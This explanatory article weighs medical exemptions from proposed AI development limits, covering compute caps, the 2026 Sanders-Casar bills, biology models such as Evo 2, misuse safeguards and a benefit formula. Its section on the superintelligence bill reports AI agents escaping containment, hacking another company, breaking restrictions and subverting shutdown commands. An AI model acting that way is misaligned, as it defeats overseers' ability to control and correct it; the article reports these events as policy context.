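# Humanitarian exemptions from AI development limits: weighing medical benefits against the erosion of a bright-line rule

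## What limits on AI development forbid, and what an exemption is

A humanitarian exemption from an AI development limit is permission to build, for medical or similar purposes, an AI system that the limit would otherwise forbid. The limit may ban training systems above a certain size, or ban systems above a certain level of ability. People who propose such limits want to prevent a catastrophe, above all a permanent loss of human control over AI. The argument for an exemption is that a forbidden system might help patients.

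Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a large model to find new treatments for tuberculosis, and the model would exceed the limit. Whoever decides on the request has to weigh the expected benefit to patients against two risks. Direct risk is the added chance of catastrophe from the exempted model itself. Erosion risk is the added chance of catastrophe because the exemption weakens the limit for everyone. Even a harmless model can carry erosion risk if other developers cite its exemption to argue for their own.

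### What the limits count

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In training, computers run data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. Post-training is further training of a model that is already trained. For instance, the hospitals might train an existing language model further on case notes. Using a trained model, for instance to read a patient's scan, does not change its parameters.

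A narrow model handles one kind of task or data, such as protein structures, while a general-purpose model can do many kinds of intellectual work, including medicine.

Most of the proposed limits measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates this number by multiplying the model's parameters by its training tokens, the small units into which developers split their data, and then by six. If the hospitals train a model of 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the run takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure is the same whether the tokens come from genomes or from the open internet, so a FLOP count cannot distinguish a narrow model from a general-purpose one.

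The drafters are concerned with what a system can do. They count arithmetic instead because a developer can calculate it before a training run begins, whereas nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also argues that inspectors could verify a limit on computation, because AI chips are expensive and specialized and the most advanced models need thousands of them. The paper's draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

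Smaller facilities leave fewer detectable traces. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s (Nvidia processors for AI work) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually detect. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

Computation is an even rougher measure of danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and give this as a reason to set the limit low. Algorithms also improve each year, so the same number of operations can produce a more capable system. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold must come down over time to keep covering the same dangers. A medical project that needs no exemption this year could therefore need one in a few years without having grown.

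### Compute caps and the proposed thresholds

A compute cap bans training runs that use more than a stated number of FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set thresholds, while the other four deal with verification and do not set a number. The four with thresholds are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

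| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Ban on post-training above | Ban on computing speed above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | no figure | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | no figure | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
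| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | no figure | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The strictest and loosest caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is four times their own cap and 1/250 of the cap in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Scher and colleagues set their cap below the training compute of models that already existed because they want to halt the growth of AI abilities rather than only slow it.

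The tuberculosis model, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would need an exemption under only one of the four proposals, MIRI's, because it uses three times the compute that proposal allows. It is well below Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap, and below even the level at which the other two proposals begin to require a licence. How much medical work a cap restricts depends first of all on where the cap is set, so a dispute about an exemption may really be about whether the cap is too low.

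Post-training needs its own limit because a developer can make an existing model considerably more capable with a fraction of the compute used to train it. If the hospitals used 2 × 10²³ FLOP to adapt a finished model instead of training one from scratch, they would still break the MIRI limit for post-training. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a license for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, whatever the FLOP count.

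The limits on chips and speed reinforce the limits on total computation. The MIRI draft prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices, outside a monitored facility. Small unmonitored clusters are tolerable under such a scheme because they are slow. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of its rated speed, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the 10²⁴ cap. A cluster of 100,000 would pass the cap in seven hours.

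None of these training thresholds counts the operations used to run a finished model. Scher and colleagues say they want to preserve access to current, safe applications. A hospital therefore needs no exemption to run an existing model on its patients' scans.

### Other kinds of limit

A capability ban forbids AI systems that can do certain things, however much computation they took. It targets the danger directly and allows large but harmless narrow models that a compute cap would prohibit. Its weakness is that someone has to test or predict what a system can do, and experts can disagree.

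Research restrictions forbid work on certain methods. The MIRI draft includes them alongside its cap because better algorithms could make a permitted training run as dangerous as a forbidden one. Its restrictions cover research that advances toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) or would make the agreement harder to verify. Exemptions from research restrictions are harder to contain than exemptions from a cap. A regulator can keep an exempted model secure, but a training method invented for reading medical scans will probably work on other data too, and nobody can recall it after publication.

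A moratorium on data centers acts one step earlier, on the buildings and equipment. It limits how much computation is available to everyone rather than forbidding any particular model, so medical developers find computation scarcer and more expensive.

### The two American bills of 2026

The first of two bills before the US Congress is the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on March 25. A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or very high power per server rack.

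S. 4214 contains no medical exemption. The ban would apply to a drug company's new computing center just as it would to a chatbot company's. However, the bill does not forbid training runs, and existing data centers could keep operating, so the tuberculosis project could go ahead if it found capacity to rent. The bill would also bar exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI use to any country without comparable laws, so a hospital group abroad might lose its supply.

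The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions and one of those laws expressly ended it. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, and a say for local communities. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that a moratorium would "slow critical services" and raise costs for families and small businesses, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The coalition did not mention medicine in that statement, though it presumably counted hospitals among critical services. CongressDocket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a tracking page, lists no action on the bill after the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate commerce committee.

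The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a capability ban that also includes a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. The announcement followed an incident in which more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

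*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems. Separately, it would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A company that broke the law would face dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and a person would face up to 20 years in prison.

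The phrase "match or exceed" sets the bar at human level, whereas the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the bar as exceeding human ability. A general-purpose model that equals but does not surpass good doctors and chemists would be illegal under the first wording and might be legal under the second. A narrow model falls outside this part of the definition either way, since it works in one domain.

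But the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some knowledge of how pathogens work is useful for designing both vaccines and weapons, so a narrow biology model, such as one for tuberculosis, could conceivably fall under this clause even though it is far from superintelligent.

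The sponsors' summary lists no exception for medicine or anything else, but it is short and may omit one, so anyone applying the bill would need to check the operative text. At the launch, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke excitedly about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". These remarks concern the bill's scope, because Casar expects the breakthroughs to come from systems the bill does not restrict.

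Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, expects medical progress to come from the systems that the bill would stop. In a statement from ITIF (2026), he called the ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, and because China would carry on regardless. Casar and Castro are both predicting where medical progress will come from, and neither offered evidence in these statements. Castro named no treatment that needs a forbidden system. A medical exemption would add little if Casar is right, but it would save lives if Castro is right.

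Other critics object to the bill's reach. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even for several years, but rejects a permanent ban by one country alone. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. This objection has some force, because *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes among the banned systems those with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" and describes existing AI agents that found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break their restrictions. If current general-purpose models do fall under the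 ban, the hospitals could lose tools they already have, and the request for an exemption would concern present patients as well as future ones.

### Rules, standards and two forms of exemption

Lawyers have long distinguished bright-line rules from standards, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP differs from a ban on systems that match human performance in this way. A simple fact, such as a number, can settle whether someone has broken a bright-line rule, without anyone judging the merits of the case. Under the FLOP cap, which is a bright-line rule, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a violation regardless of whether the model was dangerous or the cause was good. A standard requires a decision-maker to judge each case on its merits. One example is among S. 4214's conditions for ending the moratorium, which include federal review to ensure that AI products do not threaten "the future of humanity". The superintelligence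 bill's definition is also closer to a standard, since people can argue at length about what counts as a broad range of tasks.

An exemption can be categorical or case-by-case. A categorical exemption covers a whole class of work, with no decision on each case. For example, a clause might say that the cap does not apply to models trained only on protein sequences. A case-by-case exemption covers one named project after review. The regulator might examine the tuberculosis proposal, for instance, and permit a single run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a named facility. The MIRI draft also allows for carve-outs.

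The protein clause keeps most of the clarity of the cap, because an inspector can check what data went into the model. A clause for "medical AI" would be less clear, and if any developer with a sincere medical purpose could qualify, it would admit much of what the cap was meant to stop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes starting out as a biologist in search of better treatments for major diseases, and entering AI in 2014 because he believed it would become the most effective way to speed up that search. He does not ask for a medical exemption, and there is no reason to doubt his motive, but Anthropic builds general-purpose models. Case-by-case review avoids this problem by examining the model instead of the motive, but it brings back the judgment on the merits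 that a bright-line rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

*A Narrow Path* requires a license for training runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A medical developer who obtains one is following the rule, and other developers can apply on the same terms. The license leaves the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP unchanged. Only permission to exceed that cap would be an exemption in the sense used here, and only such permission could set a precedent against the cap.

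### What is in force

As of early December 2026, no binding international cap on AI training is known to be in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. Neither American bill is law, and the superintelligence bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune. President Trump has resisted calls for greater government oversight of AI.

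Existing laws mostly regulate how companies develop large models and do not forbid the models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model and report serious incidents, among other duties, but the training remains lawful. Fortune reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. A medical developer may find such duties burdensome and ask for relief, but that would be a smaller request than an exemption from a ban, with less at stake on either side.

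Some slowdowns are voluntary. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the leading companies to go more slowly. He proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing, and speed limits on the use of AI to build its own successors. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Such a delay binds only the company that adopts it. If Anthropic decided that a medical project could not wait, it could shorten the delay without an exemption from a regulator.

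## Checking whether the medical work needs an exemption and what else the model could do

A medical project may not need an exemption. Before anyone weighs the benefit to patients against the risk of catastrophe, the applicant should explain whether the project trains a model or only uses one, how many FLOP the training takes, and whether a smaller model, a finished model or better data could do the same job. If the project still needs a forbidden training run, the decision-maker has to ask what else the model could do.

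### Training a model or only using one

A hospital that only uses a finished model needs no exemption from any of the four proposed caps. This is true even if the hospital writes better instructions for the model or lets the model search patient records, because neither changes the model's parameters.

Scher and colleagues do count fine-tuning, which is post-training on a smaller, specialized dataset, but it rarely takes enough computation to matter. For example, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the DNA model Evo 2 on thousands of genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They wanted to design new phages that might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested multiplied and suppressed the right bacteria. These genomes have about 5,400 letters each, and Evo 2 treats each letter as one token.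 If the researchers used 10,000 genomes and the largest version of Evo 2, which has 40.3 billion parameters, each pass through the data took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They could have made several hundred passes before reaching 10²² FLOP, where the MIRI draft begins to require approval.

The tuberculosis hospitals could take the same route. The tuberculosis bacterium has a genome of about 4.4 million letters, so 50,000 genomes from patients would make about 220 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the largest Evo 2 model on all the genomes once would take about 5.3 × 10²² FLOP. The hospitals would need approval under the MIRI draft, but they would use only about half of the compute it allows for post-training.

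Many developers already fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, counts 253 made this way.

### Counting the operations

The largest biomedical models exceed the strictest proposed cap but fall far below the loosest. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate the training computation of their own model, the protein models ESM3 and xTrimo, and several language models. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) report the figure for EDEN, a family of DNA models that Basecamp Research built with Nvidia to design treatments. The figure for ESMC, a protein model that Biohub (2026) released in May, comes from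 AlphaNeural's model listing, *ESMC 6B*.

| Model | Training data | Training FLOP | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (40B) | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| EDEN (28B) | DNA | up to 1.95 × 10²⁴ | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| ESM3 (98B) | proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| xTrimo (100B) | proteins | 6 × 10²³ | allowed | allowed | allowed |
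| ESMC (6B) | proteins | 2.37 × 10²³ | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| AlphaFold 3 | molecular structures | probably about 10²³ or less | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | mostly text | 3.28 × 10²⁴ | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | mostly text | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

The entry for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of how proteins and other molecules fit together, is an inference. Epoch AI found that training the leading protein language models, such as the ESM series, takes about ten times as much computation as training the leading specialized models, such as AlphaFold.

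Evo 2 could have used four times as much computation without exceeding a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, and over 400 times as much without exceeding a cap of 10²⁷. A narrow biology project that asks for an exemption from either cap should therefore have to explain why it needs so much more than its predecessors. Under the MIRI cap of 10²⁴, DNA models do need an exemption, but whether ESM3 needs one depends on how its computation is counted. ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, and Brixi and colleagues list 771 billion training tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP from those figures, less than half the cap, whereas Brixi and colleagues' estimate is 7% above it. ESM3 probably went through its data more than once, which would explain the difference. A regulator should ask how many tokens the model will process in total, since an applicant who reports only the size of the dataset could understate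 the computation by half.

A training run of this size is too large to hide. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of EDEN's, needs 200 times as much computation and would take the same chips four years. With 1,000 H100s at 40% of rated speed, it takes about two months. Any serious project of this kind will need a large facility, which inspectors would already be monitoring under the MIRI draft.

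A project under the MIRI cap can still need special permission, because above 10²² FLOP developers may use only methods on an official approved list. Evo 2 uses a new architecture, StripedHyena 2, which such a list might not include, so even a smaller version trained well below the cap could have needed the regulator to approve its method. That would be a narrower request than an exemption from the cap, and the applicant might avoid it by choosing an older design.

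These verdicts could change as models grow. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for the top protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 6.0. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, describe this as a slowdown from the rapid scaling of 2017 to 2021. If biology models had kept growing at 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's level in February 2025, the largest would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP around April 2026 and would pass 10²⁷ in late 2029. The 2026 models in the table fall short of that path. EDEN used slightly less computation than Evo 2, and ESMC used about a tenth as much. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but neither suggests that biology models will soon reach the looser caps.

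### A smaller model, a finished model or better data

For protein work, a smaller model already does much of what a larger one was supposed to do. ESMC took less than a quarter of ESM3's training computation. Biohub then built ESMFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins from ESMC's output. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests. Biohub also used it to design proteins that bind to five drug targets, and confirmed in the laboratory that designs worked. The figure for ESMC doesn't include ESMFold2's training, but ESMC used only about a quarter of the computation the MIRI cap allows.

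The comparison for DNA is closer. Brixi and colleagues also trained a version of Evo 2 with 6.5 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. This took about 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the MIRI cap and 1/24 of the compute used for the large version. They tested both versions on ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants and their medical significance. For changes to a single letter in the parts of genes that code for proteins, the large version came fourth and the small one fifth. For insertions and deletions in those regions, both beat every other model in the comparison. The large version was more reliable at detecting damage to certain small regulatory RNAs and more accurate at completing genes. An exemption for the large version would have allowed a modest improvement in diagnosis and probably a greater one in design.

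A regulator could ask any applicant for the same comparison. The hospitals could reduce their tuberculosis model from 50 billion to 15 billion parameters, which would cut the training run to 9 × 10²³ FLOP. They would then have to show which medical task the smaller model fails. They could also estimate the larger model's benefit before training it. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, the methods paper for EDEN, found that performance followed a predictable curve as models and datasets grew a thousandfold. But such a curve predicts how well a model will guess missing DNA, and a better guess does not necessarily lead to a better drug.

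Better data can replace some of the computation. Munsamy and colleagues trained three pairs of models, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on part of Evo 2's public dataset, and the other on BaseData, Basecamp Research's own collection, which has longer stretches of DNA from many more species. Every model trained on the same amount of DNA. As computation increased, errors on test data fell faster for the models trained on BaseData. Epoch AI likewise concludes that progress in biological AI depends more on the quality and supply of data than on computation. A group of hospitals may therefore gain more by pooling its samples than by winning an exemption. But Basecamp Research still went on to train a model almost as large as Evo 2, presumably because it wanted the benefits of both better data and more computation.

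Finished models can also be compressed into smaller ones. Arc Institute reports that Fang and colleagues compressed Evo 2 into a compact model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, which cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. Compression can't replace an exemption if the large model doesn't exist yet, because someone has to train it first. But Scher and colleagues intend existing models to remain in use, so under their cap DNA researchers would keep Evo 2 but lose its successor.

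The applicant could also wait. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If biology models improved at even part of that rate, a project slightly above the threshold would soon fit under it. But the delay would harm patients, and waiting works only if methods keep improving and the threshold doesn't drop. The MIRI draft is meant to slow such improvements, and it allows officials to lower the threshold.

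### Whether medicine needs general-purpose models

All the biomedical models in the table are narrow, meaning they work with molecules and cannot read a medical journal. Supporters of limits tend to believe such models can deliver the medical gains, and Scher and colleagues want their research restrictions to leave room for "safe and beneficial narrow AI models". Critics such as Castro expect the gains to come from the more capable systems that the limits would stop.

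The evidence for narrow models consists of laboratory results. EDEN designed 33 antimicrobial peptides, short protein fragments that kill bacteria, and 32 worked in tests. It also designed enzymes that insert large pieces of DNA at chosen places in the genome, and half were active in human cells. Its initial training used no human, laboratory or clinical data, so EDEN achieved these results without any general knowledge of medicine. None of these peptides or enzymes is a treatment, and Munsamy and colleagues say the peptides still need work on stability, toxicity and how the body absorbs and clears them.

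That remaining work is the best argument for general-purpose models. Besides designing a molecule, someone has to choose which disease process to target, read what others have tried, plan experiments, and design and run clinical trials. A language model can help with most of these tasks, which a protein model cannot do. Even the narrow projects use general-purpose AI for such work. Biohub used AI agents to write plain-language descriptions of about 16,000 patterns that ESMC had learned. Epoch AI used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to screen about 34,000 papers for its survey, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to extract the details.

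Those models had already been trained, however, so using them requires no exemption from a compute cap. The dispute is therefore about whether medicine needs general-purpose models more capable than the existing ones. This is plausible, because general-purpose models have improved quickly and each generation has been more useful in research than the last. But that argument extrapolates from past progress, while the case for narrow models rests on molecules that researchers have made and tested. An applicant could strengthen the case for a larger model by naming a medical task that the best current models fail and giving reasons to expect that a larger one would succeed.

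If narrow models are enough for the medical work, exempting only those models would sacrifice little medical benefit. But if the largest gains need general-purpose models, a narrow exemption would miss most of the benefit, and a broader one would permit the systems the limit is meant to stop.

The size of a request helps to distinguish medical projects from general-purpose ones. Epoch AI estimates that the largest biology training runs use about a hundredth of the compute of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. If a project described as medical requests 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 40 times what Evo 2 used, a regulator should assume that it is building a general-purpose model unless its developers can show otherwise.

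### General abilities in a medical model

A project that needs an exemption still has to pass an assessment of direct risk. The risk most relevant to the purpose of the limits is that training a model for medicine will also give it broader abilities.

Some evidence suggests this can happen even without text. Language models can learn a new pattern from a few examples in their instructions, with no further training, and researchers had assumed this ability came from properties of human language. According to Arc Institute, Breslow and colleagues found the same ability in Evo 2, which outperformed language models of similar size from the Qwen3 family. Large models may therefore develop a general skill at finding patterns from any sufficiently rich data.

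Evo 2 was trained only on DNA, so it could not have learned about people, computers or money, and by itself it produces only DNA sequences. Finding patterns in those sequences is far from planning to disempower humanity. The chance that such a model would escape human control looks very small, even at several times its present size.

The assessment changes if the hospitals train their tuberculosis model on case notes and medical journals as well as genomes. The model would have to learn ordinary language to process the notes, and the developers would probably add general text to teach it. The result would be a language model with unusually good medical knowledge, which further training could adapt to other work. At 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would use about as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. Its direct risk would come from its data and scale, whatever its developers intended, so a regulator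 should treat it as a general-purpose model until tests show otherwise.

### Biological misuse

The more serious danger with narrow models is that someone will use them to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or toxin.

Brixi and colleagues tried to limit this danger in Evo 2 by leaving out of the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. In their tests, Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of such viruses, and its scores showed no correlation with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses. When they tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, its output was essentially random.

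These results are encouraging for the model in its original form, but they are weaker evidence about what a skilled person could do by modifying it, because Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may get around the protection. Anyone can download Evo 2's parameters, and Arc Institute counts more than 100,000 downloads from one site alone. A regulator that wants to know the direct risk of an exempted model should have testers fine-tune it under secure conditions and then repeat the tests.

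Biohub also assessed the risks of ESMC and ESMFold2 before release, and tested whether they improved performance on tasks relevant to misuse. It decided to publish the parameters of both models. Its own online platform restricts requests involving controlled pathogens and toxins, and lets researchers with a legitimate need apply for wider access. These restrictions do not apply to anyone who downloads the models and runs them elsewhere.

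Precautions of either kind are rare. Epoch AI searched the papers behind the 1,196 models it surveyed and found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. It found a documented risk assessment before release for 2.5% and reported tests for dangerous abilities for 2.3%. Frontier language models account for more than half of the models with safeguards. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked, and many of the models without them may be harmless.

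Most of these models are also far too small for any compute cap to cover. Where Epoch AI could estimate training computation, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI also thinks that computation may matter even less for misuse than for biological AI in general. Refusing an exemption to a large biology model would therefore remove only a small part of the danger, while lowering the cap enough to cover the small models would do great damage to medicine. Puri compared the computing power needed for ordinary work and for several digital crimes, such as disinformation and voice-cloning fraud, and found that predicting protein structures took more than any of the crimes. A limit on computing power low enough to prevent those crimes would therefore also prevent biologists from predicting protein structures.

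President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the reports had to cover cybersecurity, adversarial testing and other ways of managing risk. The order did not forbid any model. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, about a month before the release of Evo 2, which would have exceeded the biological threshold more than twentyfold. ESMC would have exceeded it too. A medical exemption would be more lenient toward models trained on biological data, which the order had singled out for closer attention.

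Under a capability ban such as the Sanders-Casar bill, tests like those on Evo 2 could determine whether a project needs an exemption. A vaccine developer would have to show that its model cannot help design biological weapons, and a low FLOP count would not be enough.

### Theft and reuse of methods

An exempted model might be safe in its developer's hands but dangerous in someone else's. Theft is not a concern for Evo 2 or ESMC, because their parameters are public. It is a concern for closed models, and most of all for general-purpose ones, because a thief would get the capabilities the cap was meant to withhold without a training run that inspectors could detect.

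The thief could also run and retrain the model without a large facility. At two bytes per parameter, the tuberculosis model would take up about 100 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary portable drive. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than ten times the size of the model. The thief could use them to run it or retrain it for new purposes. An exemption for a closed model is therefore only as safe as the developer's security, and a medical research group may have less experience protecting secrets than a large AI company.

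Medical researchers normally publish their methods, so the methods can spread without theft. Some projects have little to offer general AI developers because they borrow their main method from general AI. EDEN's developers, for example, compared three model designs and found that the Transformer, the standard design behind chatbots, learned DNA best as models grew. Evo 2, by contrast, introduced a new architecture that ran up to three times as fast as a well-optimized Transformer on very long sequences. If that advantage carries over to text, a biology project has given every AI developer a faster way to train on long documents.

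A cap would not prevent most such discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computation used to develop 36 training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to eight H100 GPUs or to the computation used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 1/25,000 of the MIRI cap. An exempted project is therefore unlikely to be the only place where a new method could emerge.

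Under a strict cap, an exempted medical run may be the only place where anyone can test a new method at full size. Barnett notes that confirming an innovation at large scale can take much more computation than inventing it. Other developers would have many promising ideas but no legal way to learn which work in large models. A medical team that published the details of its exempted run would give them that information. The risk is smallest when the team uses methods that developers have already proved at that scale, as EDEN's team largely did.

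## Estimating the health benefit of an exemption

If a project needs a forbidden training run and its direct risk looks acceptable, the regulator has to estimate how much patients would gain from an exemption. An applicant may greatly overstate this gain by claiming the whole value of the treatment, such as saving a fifth of the people who die of a disease each year. The gain is usually far smaller because refusing an exemption seldom means that the drug never arrives. Other researchers keep working with smaller models, existing models and ordinary laboratory methods, and one of them will probably find the same drug or a similar one later.

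The benefit of the exemption is how much sooner the treatment arrives because someone exceeded the limit. This time can matter a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### The formula

A regulator can estimate the benefit by multiplying five numbers:

Lives saved = yearly deaths × share the treatment would avert × years gained × chance of success × share of the gain that depends on exceeding the limit

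Suppose a disease kills 600,000 people a year, about as many as malaria. A new treatment would prevent a fifth of these deaths, and the exempted project would make it available six months sooner. The project has a one in ten chance of success, and a model permitted under the limits could save half of those six months.

600,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3,000

The exemption would save 3,000 lives on average. The project would most likely fail and save nobody, but it would save 30,000 lives if it succeeded. An applicant who counted every life the treatment would save over ten years, and ignored the chance of failure, would claim 1.2 million lives, 400 times the estimate.

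The formula has no term for the years a new drug takes to reach most of the patients who need it, and it doesn't need one if the drug would spread at the same pace with or without the exemption. If approval comes six months earlier, every later stage of the drug's spread also comes six months earlier, so the total gain is still six months of its eventual full effect. But some patients may never get the drug, and the applicant has to lower the share of deaths averted to account for them.

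The last factor is easy to count twice or leave out. It is 1 if the applicant has already compared the project with the best permitted method, but if the comparison was with no AI work, it must reduce the estimate by the benefit a permitted model would have delivered. When no permitted method would ever find the treatment, the years gained run until the limit ends or a better treatment replaces it.

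A model can also help by finding drugs that are more likely to work. The formula then uses the increase in the chance of success, and the years gained are the years until another team would have succeeded. Suppose the model raises the chance from 8% to 10%, and the next successful drug would otherwise take five years. The result is 600,000 × 0.2 × 5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 6,000 lives, twice as many as in the first calculation. Because improving the odds can save more lives than speeding up design, an applicant should explain which of the two the model is expected to do.

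### Benefits other than lives saved

Many treatments relieve suffering without preventing deaths. Everson (2026), in *Takeda’s zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*, reports that 64 million people have psoriasis, a chronic skin disease. A drug that clears their skin would save few lives, so the formula above would assign it almost no benefit.

Health economists handle such cases with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which equals one year in full health. They give each state of health a weight, usually based on surveys, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Then they multiply the weight by the number of years a person spends in that state. Someone who lives ten years at a weight of 0.7 has seven QALYs. A treatment that raises the weight to 0.8 for those ten years adds one QALY, even if the person lives no longer.

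The formula can also measure the benefit in QALYs if the deaths averted each year are replaced with the number of patients treated times the average improvement in their quality-of-life weight. Suppose a new psoriasis drug would reach 5 million people and raise that weight by 0.05, a gain of 250,000 QALYs a year. With the same six months gained, the same one in ten chance and the same dependence of one half, the exemption's expected benefit is 6,250 QALYs.

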